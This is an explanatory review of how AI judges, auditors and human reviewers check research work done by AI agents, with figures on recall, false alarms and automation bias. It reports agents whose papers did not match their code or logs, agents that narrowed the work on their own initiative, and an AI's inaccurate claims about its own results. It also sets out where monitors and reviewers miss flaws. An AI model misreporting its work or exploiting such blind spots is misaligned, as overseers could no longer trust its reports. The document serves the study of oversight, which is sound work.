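The judge was GPT-6 Astra, running as an agent that could inspect the files. It graded every submission four times by answering a list of questions, such as whether the numbers in the paper trace to the logs. Claude Opus 5 had drafted the questions from the scientists' conditions, and the scientists then made 112 edits to them. A submission passed the integrity check only if it passed every integrity question.

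Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed the integrity check, and none met all of the scientists' conditions. The table, from the re-analysis by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, gives the results for each agent.

| Agent | Submissions that passed (of 15) | Average share of integrity questions passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% |
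| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% |

The failed questions were mostly about whether the paper matched the code and whether its numbers came from the recorded results. Questions about open cheating, such as typing in results or training on the test set, almost never failed. Lee and colleagues mention lenient self-checking and agents reducing the scope of the work on their own initiative among the likely causes. The agents knew the rules in advance and had several chances to check their work against them, so having an agent review its own paper was not enough.

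The all-or-nothing rule makes the pass rate sensitive to the judge's mistakes. With about 18 integrity questions per submission, a judge that wrongly failed 3% of the questions on sound submissions would reject 42% of those submissions (1 − 0.97¹⁸), if its mistakes were independent. This may matter for GPT-6 Astra's papers, four of which failed on a total of only about six questions. It can't explain the results of the bottom six agents in the table, which failed between a third and almost half of the questions.

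The judge's failure rate of 84% (114 submissions) isn't comparable to the 27.9% of papers in which human reviewers recorded a violation. The agents and research problems were different. The judge also had to fail a submission for any one of about 18 faults, whereas the reviewers could decide that a fault was an ordinary weakness rather than a violation.

### A second judge

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the agent with the best results, so it may have favored its own work. To check, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same prompt, questions and grading code. It ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the open-weight models) in the same order. That order therefore probably didn't result from an OpenAI judge preferring OpenAI's models, although 30 submissions are too few to confirm the whole ranking.

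However, the second judge passed twice as many submissions as the first in a stratified sample of 30. If the same were true of all 135, about 42 would pass instead of 21, though the stratified sampling makes this a rough estimate. Most would still fail, but the number that pass depends on the judge. The two judges also ran in different software with different restrictions on opening files, so the difference may not come from the models.

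The comparison can't show which judge was closer to the truth, because the second may have missed real faults or the first may have raised false alarms. To find out, people would have to read the submissions on which the judges disagreed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote that they knew of no study that had checked integrity verdicts claim by claim against blinded human labels.

They compared the judge's scores with those of their own number-tracing program on 99 submissions and found only a weak association. For at least one agent, the judge passed the headline numbers, but the program couldn't trace most of the numbers in the agent's papers. Those papers are worth checking again, but the judge may still have been right, because the program also fails to certify many correct numbers.

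### Matching the flaws that experts found

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared model auditors directly with experts, but it used human-written benchmark tasks instead of agents' papers, so the recall figures may not carry over to agents' work. Still, the flaws were real, and many were of kinds also found in agents' work, such as a program that doesn't do what the text says.

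The BenchGuard system gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software settings in one prompt. The model looks for contradictions among them without running the code.

The best test used 50 tasks from BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics problems. Independent experts had revised 17 of the tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 issues (54.2%), and the five models' combined findings covered 20 (83.3%). Another model matched the five models' findings to the experts' issues, but people checked every exact match counted in the 83.3% and found no mistakes.

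The 83.3% is the combined recall of five models, and a single auditor is unlikely to reach it. If the models had missed issues independently, their separate results suggest that only about one of the 24 issues would have been missed by all five, but four were.

The five models returned 383 findings on the 50 tasks, or almost eight per task, counting repeats. Of these, 272 did not match the experts' issues. Tu and colleagues sorted through those 272 in less than an hour and judged 24 to be strong possible flaws, covering five separate problems. The rest included warnings about scoring, debatable choices of analysis and requests for minor clarification.

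The experts had missed some flaws too. In one task, the reference program drops two samples that the instructions never mention. All five models reported this, but the experts had not. Scoring the models against the experts' list would count these reports as five false alarms.

In a second benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, BenchGuard found 12 flaws in 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all 12. In one task, the instructions named a heart-signal file, `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution read a different file, `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. The authors and nine subject experts had missed these flaws in several earlier rounds of review.

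Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the 12 flaws can't be used to measure recall, because the audit itself produced the list, which leaves out any flaws the audit missed. The list can still be used to compare ways of auditing. GPT-5.4 found 7 of the 12 from the task files alone, and 10 when it also saw a program that an agent had written for the task, along with the program's score and log.

### Checking a model's verdicts by hand

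*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) studies a 21,000-line Python tool that Claude wrote over several weeks. The tool isn't research code, but the study includes a careful human check of model verdicts on Claude's statements. Claude Sonnet 5 and Codex GPT-5.6 Sol each compared about 3,900 statements that Claude had made to the user with the code, its history and the session transcripts. In one statement, Claude said that the program called four functions "millions of times", although Claude's own measurement half a minute earlier had counted at most 296,681 calls to any of them.

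Sonnet rated 94.3% of simple factual statements as accurate, along with 91.1% of explanations of how existing code worked and 89.3% of diagnoses of a problem's cause. Replies usually contained several statements, so 23.0% of them had at least one error, even excluding proposed code fixes.

A person then checked 400 verdicts, half of which had reported a deficiency. The person agreed with 98.2% of the verdicts on simple facts and 93.3% of those on proposed fixes, the lowest rate of the four categories. Correcting the disagreements would have changed the estimated accuracy of Claude's statements by at most 0.6 percentage points in any category.

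These results are better than those of most audits of whole programs or papers, probably in part because each verdict was about a single statement and the model could keep gathering evidence until it had enough. An auditor of a whole paper also has to decide which statements to check and notice what the paper leaves out. The person presumably also knew the model's verdict, which can make it easier to agree.

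### An audit with replies from authors

A conference audit is a different kind of check because the papers' authors know their own code and can contest mistaken findings. At STAI-X 2026, Dong and colleagues' agent used GPT-5.5 to check 133 tables and figures from 36 accepted papers, with up to 30 minutes for each table or figure. Dong and colleagues don't describe the papers as agents' work.

The agent's runs produced output for only 48 of the 133 results. The agent decided that 68 of the other 85 required no action from the authors, for example because they had stated that the full experiment would take too long or that the data was private. It judged that the remaining 17 needed clarification or repair, along with three results whose code had run but gave incomplete or different output.

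Human reviewers approved 20 requests to authors about ten papers. Fourteen were about missing code, and nine of the 20 concerned one paper. Dong and colleagues don't report how many requests the reviewers rejected, so the approval rate is unknown. The agent's records mark 20 results as needing action, the same as the number of approved requests. This suggests that the reviewers rejected few or none, unless someone updated the records after the review.

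All ten groups of authors changed their code, and two also revised their papers. The agent then checked the replies and recommended closing 15 of the 20 requests. It had run the code successfully for nine of these. For the other six, it had confirmed only that the missing code was now there.

Reviewers closed two more requests without asking the authors for anything else. In one of these, the agent had reported that a calculation was still missing, but a reviewer found it elsewhere in the submitted code. The last three requests needed further explanation from the authors.

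The changes are good, though not conclusive, evidence that most of the requests had some basis. An unresolved request kept a paper out of the proceedings, so authors may have found it easier to comply than to argue. The replies can't be used to estimate recall, because only authors who received a request had something to answer.

### How authors' statements change an audit

Dong and colleagues repeated the first stage of the audit on 39 results from the ten papers that had received requests, this time using GPT-5.6 Sol. In three runs with the authors' completed checklists, the agent judged that 22, 25 and 21 results needed action. In three runs with blank checklists, it flagged 28, 29 and 27. The completed checklists gave the agent reasons, such as a disclosed limit on the data, to excuse some failures.

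Checklists could also cause the model to miss a real error. One checklist included an instruction to build a table from saved experimental results. In all three runs with this checklist, the model built the table without rerunning the experiments. In one of the runs without it, the model went back to the code that had generated the data and found that the code used a different threshold from the paper's.

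A research agent that filled in its own checklist could misdirect an auditor in the same way, even without intending to. One remedy is to audit the work first without the author's explanations and then with them, and to have a person review any finding that appears only in the first audit.

### Estimating how many flaws everyone missed

Nobody has a full list of the flaws in real work, so an evaluator can only estimate recall. One way is to have people check a random sample of the items the auditor passed, as Leith did with the 200 clean verdicts.

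Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 statements, reports errors in 57, and is right about all of them. A person then checks 50 of the 943 statements that it passed:

- If the person finds one error, there are probably about 19 among the 943. The auditor has then found 57 of 76 errors, a recall of 75%.
- If the person finds none, the error rate among the passed statements could still be as high as 5.8%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval. That would be 55 missed errors and a recall of 51%.
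- If the person checks 300 statements and finds none, the upper limit falls to 1.0%, or about nine missed errors, and recall is at least 86%.

A small sample with no errors is weak evidence of high recall, because the auditor passes many more items than it flags. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the judge passed only 21 submissions, few enough for people to read them all. Doing so would show how many flawed papers the judge passed, and reading a sample of the 114 it failed would help estimate how many sound papers it rejected.

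Sampling works only if the person doing the checking finds the errors. When people may miss some too, two readers can search the same work without seeing each other's findings, and the evaluator can count how many flaws both found. If the first finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

The first reader should find about the same share of the flaws the second reader found (m/n₂) as of all flaws (n₁/N), so N is about n₁n₂/m. For the BIXBench tasks, the experts found 24 issues. The models found 20 of these, plus five more if all five strong possible flaws are real. The estimated total is then 24 × 25 / 20, or 30. The experts and models together found 29, so about one would remain.

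That estimate is probably too low, because the formula assumes that the two readers' misses are independent, and some flaws are hard for everyone. If each reader finds 90% of the easy half of the flaws and 50% of the hard half, its true recall is 70%, but it will find about 76% of the flaws that the other reader found. The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither reader could find. An evaluator should therefore pair readers who work differently, such as a person and an executing auditor. The evaluator should also confirm each flaw before counting it, since a false alarm in one list will rarely match anything in the other.

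The reviews collected by Tang and colleagues show that two human reviewers may find violations in largely different papers. They include 189 pairs of reviews of the same paper. The 47 violations were spread over 39 papers, so both reviewers recorded a violation in only 8 to 12 pairs. When one reviewer recorded a violation, another reviewer of the same paper also did so roughly 25% to 40% of the time. If every recorded violation was correct and reviewers missed violations independently, a single reviewer caught only that share of the papers with a violation, and about 45% to 65% of the papers had one, rather than 27.9%.

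These figures come from very few pairs, and some reviewers probably saw the same problem but didn't consider it a violation. Even so, a single human review would probably leave out many real flaws, so it is a poor standard for grading a model auditor.

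## False alarms and the work they make for reviewers

When flaws are rare, most of an auditor's flags can be wrong even if its recall is high, and a person has to check every flag to find out which. With the full record, Luo and colleagues' auditor had a recall of 78.3% and a false-alarm rate of 30.0%. Suppose it checks 1,000 projects for one pitfall, and 100 of them have it. At those rates, it would flag about 78 of those 100 and 270 of the 900 sound projects, so 22% of its flags would be correct.

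The audit still helps, because a person who follows up all 348 flags will find 78 flawed projects, while someone who checks 348 projects at random will find about 35. But more than three-quarters of the follow-up work will be on sound projects.

Checking for all four pitfalls gives reviewers more false alarms to work through. The auditor's false-alarm rates for the four add up to 120%, so a project with none of the pitfalls gets 1.2 false flags on average, and 900 such projects will produce about 1,080.

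The table repeats the calculation for gpt-5.6-terra, the main auditor in Dong's studies from 2026, again with 100 flawed items in every 1,000.

| Material and number of readings | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific code, one reading | 62 | 178 | 26% |
| Scientific code, eight readings | 73 | 324 | 18% |
| General code, eight readings | 30 | 144 | 17% |
| General code with planted bugs, eight readings | 98 | 108 | 48% |
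| Data tables, four readings | 46 | 26 | 64% |

Dong planted the bugs by altering correct functions. The auditor flagged 90 of the 92 altered functions and 11 of the 92 originals, but only 33 of 110 defects that the research model had made by itself. A team that relied on the results for planted bugs would therefore expect almost half of its flags to be right, when the true share might be closer to one in six.

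Dong doesn't consider the planted set a reliable test because the checks on its construction did not work as intended. Another model also correctly distinguished planted bugs from natural ones in 96.7% of the cases where it gave an answer. It may have done this by recognizing the tasks, since the two sets had none in common.

On data tables, the auditor missed more than half of the faults, but its flags were the most precise because it flagged only 4 of 140 clean extracts. Once recall is high, precision can improve only if the false-alarm rate falls. Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% of single errors in the CRED benchmark. If one paper in ten had an error, half of the flags from an auditor with that recall would be right at a false-alarm rate of 11%, and nine in ten would be right at a rate of 1.2%.

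Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured an earlier model's precision by having an expert judge its findings. That precision would be lower on papers with fewer errors, even with the same auditor.

### What the false alarms are about

Some false alarms are plain mistakes. In Dong's study of reported results, three false flags on clean packages came from wrong calculations, and a fourth was for a syntax error that didn't exist. Running the program would settle such cases quickly.

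Some false alarms come from a badly worded task. Dong's instructions, for example, presented a whole research problem as the task, and the auditor objected that a single function did not solve it. Other findings are accurate but concern harmless issues. In all four flags on clean data extracts, the auditor asked for fuller descriptions of the columns.

The *Code Audit Report* (2025) from Agents4Science, a conference for research done mostly by AI systems, contains several kinds of false alarm. The auditor, Claude Code, examined the software for BadScientist, a study that generates fabricated papers and tests whether model reviewers accept them. It rated the submission high-risk and listed seven red flags.

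The auditor gave one of its two CRITICAL ratings to the code's use of gpt-5, gpt-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, on the grounds that these models did not exist in OpenAI's public interface "as of January 2025". OpenAI had released all four by August 2025, and the audit took place that October. The auditor had apparently treated the end of its training data as the present.

Because of this mistake, the auditor gave the model names as a reason why the code was unlikely to reproduce the paper's results, and advised reviewers to ask the authors whether the names were typos. Looking up OpenAI's current list of models would have prevented the error.

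The auditor itself conceded that three other red flags were not really defects:

- It gave empty API keys the second-highest rating, HIGH, although it noted that people normally leave their keys out of submitted code.
- It flagged prompts that tell a model to fabricate research, while acknowledging that this was the point of the study.
- It flagged the made-up data in the generated papers, which it also described as expected.

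The remaining three flags were about missing materials: the results were on an outside website, and the code for computing the reported statistics and the data used to calibrate the reviewers were absent. A human reviewer would reasonably want to know about these. But the flag about the missing results had the same CRITICAL rating as the one about the model names, so the reviewer couldn't use the ratings to tell the useful flag from the mistaken one.

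### The dispute over 872 errors in astrophysics

False alarms are harder to dismiss when the auditor calls a defensible scientific choice an error. In November 2026, Casey Handmer claimed in a post that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The case shows how much work a long list of findings can create for experts, but because human scientists wrote the papers, it doesn't show how often auditors are wrong about agents' work.

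Durrett's *In defense of astrophysics* (2026) points out that the audit was narrower than the post implied. The audit screened about 50,000 papers for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and chatbot text, and found very little. The 872 alleged errors came from a closer check of only 659 papers, an average of about 1.3 per paper.

Durrett, a computer scientist, asked Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist who knew some of the papers, for his opinion. The first error on the list concerned a 2015 paper that compared simulated galaxies with real ones. According to the model, the reported match depended on mixing different calibrations, the methods astronomers use to convert measured light into amounts of chemical elements. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, so he saw no error. He added that the model's proposed correction relied too heavily on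 one calibration. Astronomers generally avoid doing this because individual calibrations are uncertain.

Torrey had no obvious reason to protect the paper, since he co-wrote one of the papers that the audit listed as disputing that paper's claim. But he examined only a few of the 872 findings, in papers he already knew, so his review can't show what share of the list is wrong.

According to Durrett, human experts spotted the mistakes quickly, but people ended up spending their time fixing the AI's errors. It is hard to find enough people with the right knowledge. If each finding took an expert 30 minutes, the whole list would take 436 hours, or about 11 working weeks.

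The Black Spatula Project uses AI to look for errors in published papers. According to lennxa's *ai checks papers for errors*, analyzing a paper costs between 15 cents and a few dollars, and the system is wrong about an error around 10% of the time. Subject experts have to check every alleged error, and finding those experts is the project's greatest bottleneck. So human checking can limit how much an audit achieves even when about nine in ten of its findings are right.

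lennxa considers a 10% error rate a small problem, because the project only has to do more good than harm. That is reasonable if 10% of the flags are wrong. It would be a much larger problem if the system flagged 10% of sound papers, because 100,000 mostly sound papers would then produce nearly 10,000 false flags. People use the term "false-positive rate" for both quantities, so a reader should check which one a developer means.

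Published audits rarely report how long people take to check a finding. Tu and colleagues, who audited benchmark tasks with five models, sorted through 272 findings in less than an hour, an average of at most about 13 seconds each. At that speed, the 348 flags from the first example would take about an hour and a quarter. At 30 minutes each, they would take 174 hours, including 135 hours on false alarms. Thirteen seconds is enough to discard a style comment or set aside a promising finding for later, but probably not to settle a dispute like the one over calibrations.

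### Correct flags on supposedly sound work

Some flags that experimenters count as false alarms are correct. Dong's auditor raised 12 flags on supposedly clean packages of results, and 8 of them identified real defects that Dong had introduced by accident. At most 12 of the 74 packages contained such defects, so the auditor flagged at least two-thirds of the flawed ones.

The auditor had also found problems in earlier versions of the material. In a pilot, it blocked the packages because they had no script for the run described in the report. The objection was correct, and Dong added the script. In the data study, it found that a column had different names in a data card and its file.

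Such defects inflate published false-alarm rates. Let d be the share of supposedly sound items that are actually flawed. If the auditor flags a share R of those and a share F of the truly sound items, then

measured false-alarm rate = dR + (1 − d)F

Suppose 10% of the items labeled clean contain accidental flaws, and two auditors each wrongly flag 5% of the items that are truly clean. If one auditor catches 20% of the accidental flaws and the other catches 90%, their measured false-alarm rates will be 6.5% and 13.5%. The better auditor will look about twice as prone to false alarms. A perfect auditor would have a measured rate of 10%, because it would flag every mislabeled item and nothing else.

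The correction can raise precision considerably. Dong's auditor flagged 23 of the 25 results that were wrong in every file. With that recall and a false-alarm rate of 12 in 74, its precision would be 39% if one package in ten were flawed. Counting only the four real false alarms, and removing the flawed packages from the sound set, would raise precision to at least 61%.

Bad labels don't explain every high false-alarm rate, though. Dong also looked at 150 general-purpose programs that had passed all their tests, and the auditor flagged 20 of these programs in a fresh set of eight readings. Another model then extracted the inputs mentioned in each finding, and Dong ran both the program and the reference solution on them. The outputs differed for two programs and agreed for nine. The other nine findings gave no usable input, so it is unclear whether they were right. The two differences don't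 prove a defect, because the specification may allow both outputs.

Expert rereading of the flags is a good way to correct the labels, but experts make mistakes too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested PhD-level specialists on claims from long research reports written by AI agents. Without assistance, the specialists were right about only 60.8% of the claims whose answers the experimenters knew. Checking a report differs from checking code, but one expert's ruling is not always enough to settle a label. Huang and colleagues therefore keep the labels in their benchmark open to revision.

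### What filters remove

A filter can discard false alarms before anyone reads them, but it will usually discard some real findings too. A common filter shows people only the findings that the auditor rates as severe. The table shows the effect this filter would have on the findings of two of Dong's auditors of general code after eight readings, if 100 of 1,000 programs were defective.

| Auditor and findings shown | True flags | False flags | Precision |
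|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-terra, all findings | 35 | 174 | 17% |
| gpt-5.6-terra, BLOCKER only | 30 | 144 | 17% |
| claude-sonnet-4-6, all findings | 59 | 306 | 16% |
| claude-sonnet-4-6, BLOCKER only | 4 | 30 | 11% |

For claude-sonnet-4-6, the filter removes 90% of the false alarms but also 94% of the real catches. Precision fell, though this could be chance because this auditor raised only nine BLOCKER flags in the experiment. Still, neither auditor's severity ratings made its flags noticeably more trustworthy. When Dong gave claude-sonnet-4-6 an extra rule for grading findings, its recall changed by only 0.9 points, with an interval that included zero.

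Auditors can also state how confident they are in each finding. A team could then accept findings above 90% confidence without checking them, but only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the findings with 90% confidence are right. If only 60% of the accepted findings were right, the team would act on 40 false alarms in every 100. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the scores were too poorly calibrated for deciding when human review is unnecessary.

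Poorly calibrated confidence scores can still help reviewers decide what to check first, as long as findings with higher scores are right more often. A team could also check a sample of findings at each confidence level and use the results to correct the scores.

Another filter is to require several readings to agree. This works best when most readings flag each real flaw and only a few raise each false alarm. Dong's figures suggest it could help with scientific code. Among steps flagged at least once, the defective ones averaged 6.8 flags in eight readings and the sound ones averaged 4.4. Requiring six flags would probably remove a larger share of the false alarms than of the real flaws.

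On general code, defective programs averaged just under three flags and sound ones just over two. Requiring even two flags would lose about half of the catches. A team could estimate these averages for its own work by having the auditor read a few dozen checked items several times.

A second model could instead try to refute each finding. Suppose it rejects 70% of the false alarms and 15% of the true findings. In the first example, this would leave 66 true flags and 81 false ones. Precision would rise from 22% to 45%, but 12 flawed projects would no longer be flagged. A second model with equally outdated knowledge would also probably fail to reject the false claim that GPT-5 didn't exist.

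Claude ran Dong's own studies and wrote the reports, and gpt-6-astra reviewed them with access to the raw records. Dong found the reviews reliable for recomputing results but unreliable for interpreting them. A model may therefore be better at refuting a wrong calculation than at judging whether a scientific choice was defensible.

The reviews also created more work. Eight of the reports needed a total of 53 rounds of review, and most refusals were about repairs made after an earlier round, not the original measurements. If a research agent changes its work in response to a false alarm, somebody has to audit that change too.

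### Requiring evidence for each finding

An auditor can make a finding easier to check by quoting the faulty line or proposing a correction. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on published AI papers and found that the checker could propose correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. Discarding every finding without a correct fix would therefore lose about a quarter of those mistakes.

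A test that the program fails is stronger evidence, because anyone can run it. TestJack accepts only findings that come with such a test, but it also has a reference solution that must pass the test. Without a reference solution, a model may write a test that expects the wrong answer, and a correct program will fail it.

Dong tried to filter out wrong tests by having a model generate tests several more times and keeping a failure only if the program also failed tests from most of the new attempts. Of the failures kept, 12.2% still came from tests that the benchmark's own solution also failed, which was above the 2% limit Dong had set in advance. Comparing tests within a single attempt gave 12.8%, so the additional attempts made almost no difference. For programs that had already passed their visible tests, 6 of the 33 failures kept were false alarms.

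Older software can sometimes supply the expected answer. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a team that used coding agents to rewrite STAR, a program that matches short DNA or RNA sequences to their place in a genome. The team ran both versions on 10,000 yeast sequences, and in one type of test the results agreed for 99.815% of them. The original program has more than 20,000 lines of code, but the comparison leaves fewer than 20 differences to examine. A difference may still be harmless, and the comparison can't reveal an error that both versions share.

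Requiring a failing test would also exclude findings that can't be written as a simple test, such as an omitted baseline or selective reporting. For these, a team could require the auditor to list the relevant runs and quote the passage in the paper that leaves them out. A person could then check the finding against a few files instead of searching the whole record.

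## People who work from audit reports

Many auditing systems leave the final decision to a person, who often reads the auditor's report before opening any of the files. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's report without checking it, can lead this person to accept a wrong finding or to overlook a flaw because the report doesn't mention it.

Dong and colleagues mention a case of the first kind from Open Reproductions, an initiative at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. The organizers claimed a paper's result was incorrect, but the reproduction had compared running times in different units. They withdrew the claim when they found this mistake, which anyone who checked the units first would have caught.

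As an example of the second kind, suppose an auditor reports three problems in the script that scores the 91% classifier and nothing about the script that splits the data. The reviewer gets all three fixed, never opens the splitting script, and approves a result affected by data leakage. A developer surveyed for *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that colleagues would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it."

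The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave the classic account in a 2010 review of studies of people working with automated aids. They linked both errors to how people direct their attention, and concluded that experts make them too and that training and instructions don't prevent them.

### Eight reviewers and 36 inserted errors

In November 2026, Queen and colleagues reported a small experiment on people reviewing a research agent's work. They took a partly finished run of DiscoveryAgent on the protein-mutation task and had audit agents write it up as a paper. A language model then proposed 75 ways to misstate the results. The experimenters threw out the easy ones, the duplicates and those that nobody could reasonably find in the time available, which left 36 errors to insert.

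Eight participants were randomly divided into two groups of four. One group received the paper and the code, and could search the code for keywords but not use any AI tool. The other group also received the agent's checkpoints and an audit agent that could read the files but not change them or rerun the research. Participants timed themselves for one hour and wrote down the location and an explanation of each error they found.

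| | Paper and code, no AI | With an audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person (of 36) | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 (4.8%) | 14 of 33 (42.4%) |

In the study by Queen and colleagues, the audit group found fourteen times as many different inserted errors per person on average (3.50 against 0.25). The share of findings that matched an inserted error was about nine times as high in the audit group (42.4% against 4.8%). The first ratio is larger because the audit group also reported 1.6 times as many findings.

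Both ratios depend on a single match in the group without AI. If one more of that group's 21 findings had matched, the ratios would have been 7 and about 4.5. The direction of the result is more believable than its size. But with four people in each group, even if everyone in one group had outscored everyone in the other, an exact test would give a two-sided p-value of only 0.03.

The 42.4% is the share of the group's findings that matched inserted errors, which the paper's abstract calls "valid errors". The share that were valid could be higher, because the other 19 findings may include real mistakes that nobody inserted as well as false alarms. The scoring doesn't separate the two, either for these findings or for the 20 unmatched findings in the other group.

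The groups also differed in more than their access to the audit agent. Some of the inserted errors may have contradicted only the agent's logs, which the group without AI didn't have. A fairer comparison would give both groups the checkpoints, and perhaps let the group without AI use an ordinary coding agent, as many researchers now would.

Even with help, people found on average fewer than 10% of the inserted errors. The four people in the audit group together found at most 14 different errors, which left at least 22 that none of them found. An hour is not long for this task, but a conference reviewer may not spend much longer on the code.

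The experiment could not measure over-reliance. The experimenters did not have the audit agent report false findings, so they could not count how many a participant would accept. Participants overlooked many flaws, but to attribute this to the agent not reporting them, the experimenters would have to know which errors it had reported to each person. They would also need to run the agent alone. If it found ten of the errors, participants had been discarding most of its correct findings, but if it found only two, they had been finding others themselves.

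In one session, a participant did resist a wrong finding. The audit agent had flagged a statistical inconsistency, the participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper, and the agent withdrew its claim. However, an agent that gives way when challenged might also withdraw a correct finding.

### Deleting findings and adding them

Earlier experiments with general code give a better idea of what people do with a model's report. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. To train it, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and to rate the model's critiques.

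Other reviews came from contractors in the same pool, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. Some worked alone, while others started from a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own.

Contractors who used the critic left fewer serious problems out of their reviews than contractors working alone. They caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more of these than contractors working without the critic.

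The contractors improved the reviews mainly by deleting the critic's bad comments, which they did often. They added new comments less often. This is fairly good evidence that people don't accept whatever a model reports, but it gives less reason to think they will look for what the model missed.

McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating.

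The comparison favors the critic because the 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to. These answers also had no independently known errors, so some reviewers may have lowered a rating because they believed a false critique.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an even earlier experiment in which people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. McAleese and colleagues note that their code samples were short and that they didn't test bugs spread over many lines, so we can't infer much from either result about a project with dozens of files.

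*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), describes the experiment most directly relevant to problems that a report doesn't mention. The researchers inserted 48 problems into 12 short Java and Python programs and compared 72 reviews by 29 developers, almost all of them working professionals. In a third of the reviews, the developers had no earlier review to work from. In another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4, which on average contained only 42% of the inserted problems. In the last third, they started from a review that contained all of the problems, which the researchers had written themselves but presented as automatically generated.

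The developers who started from ChatGPT's incomplete review kept 89% of its points on average. Their final reviews contained a median of 50% of the inserted problems, the same as the reviews written without help. If they had kept the 42% of problems that ChatGPT found and then found half of the rest, as the unaided developers did, they would have reached about 71%. Part of the shortfall may be because the problems ChatGPT missed were also harder for people to find.

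Other measurements suggest that developers given ChatGPT's review searched less. Their final reviews listed 11.8 problems on average, including 7.1 from ChatGPT and 4.7 that they had added. Developers without a report found 7.7, although some of those would have been on ChatGPT's list. They also commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who had ChatGPT's review. Tufano and colleagues observed that people with a report mostly stayed near the lines it mentioned.

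The extra problems in the assisted reviews were mostly minor. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two outside developers rated the inserted problems 2.2 on average and ChatGPT's additional ones 1.6. The reports didn't save time either, because reviewers had to interpret each comment and check it in the code.

The experiment was small, so the equal medians don't show that the report had no effect on how many inserted problems people found. Given the standard error in the published regression, ChatGPT's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a given problem. The experimenters inserted no false findings, so the 89% could reflect good judgment, excessive trust or both.

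GPT-4 is old, and a current auditor would omit fewer problems. But *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites the experiment as the reason for caution in trusting model-written reviews, and more recent evidence is limited.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper and four raters can't establish much, and the critique may have been right. But if reading the same report makes people's opinions more alike, a team shouldn't treat agreement among the report's readers as independent confirmation.

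People may also have a model do the check. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged AI-written comments on papers from the Nature journals. One scientist explained two verdicts by writing, "I checked the validity of this item using Claude Code." This may be a good way to find the relevant lines, but if the second model misreads them in the same way as the first, the person's approval adds no assurance.

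### When the reviewer reads only the flagged files

Teams often accept an imperfect auditor because a human makes the final decision. Suppose an agent has written 1,000 files, 50 of them flawed. The auditor misses 20% of the flawed files and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, so it flags 40 flawed files and 95 sound ones. A reviewer reads those 135 files and recognizes the flaw in 90% of the 40 flawed ones.

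The reviewer confirms 36 flawed files, and another 14 remain in the project. The reviewer mistakenly dismissed four of these as false alarms, and the other ten are among the 865 files that nobody opened. Even a perfect reviewer would miss those ten, because review can make the auditor's list more accurate but can't add to it. If R is the auditor's recall and c is the share of correct flags that the reviewer confirms, the process finds a share R × c of the flaws, which is at most R.

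Missed flaws are a bigger problem for a result that depends on several files. If three of the files have flaws and the auditor has an independent 80% chance of catching each one, the probability that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

Reading only the flagged files may be a mistake, depending on how many flaws the reviewer would find without the report. The table is based on the assumptions that an unaided reviewer recognizes half of the flaws, about the median in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, and that the reviewer and the auditor miss flaws independently of each other.

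| Procedure | Files the person reads | Flawed files found (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything, without a report | 1,000 | 25 |
| Read only the flagged files | 135 | 36 |
| Read everything, then check the auditor's flags | 1,000 | 43 |

Reading only the flagged files finds more flaws than reading everything without a report, with about an eighth of the reading, because the auditor has high recall. With the 30% recall of Dong's main auditor on general code, the same procedure would find only 27% of the flaws, or about 14 files, which is fewer than the team would find by reading everything without a report. At these reading rates, the auditor's recall has to be above 56% (0.5/0.9) for reading only the flagged files to find more flaws.

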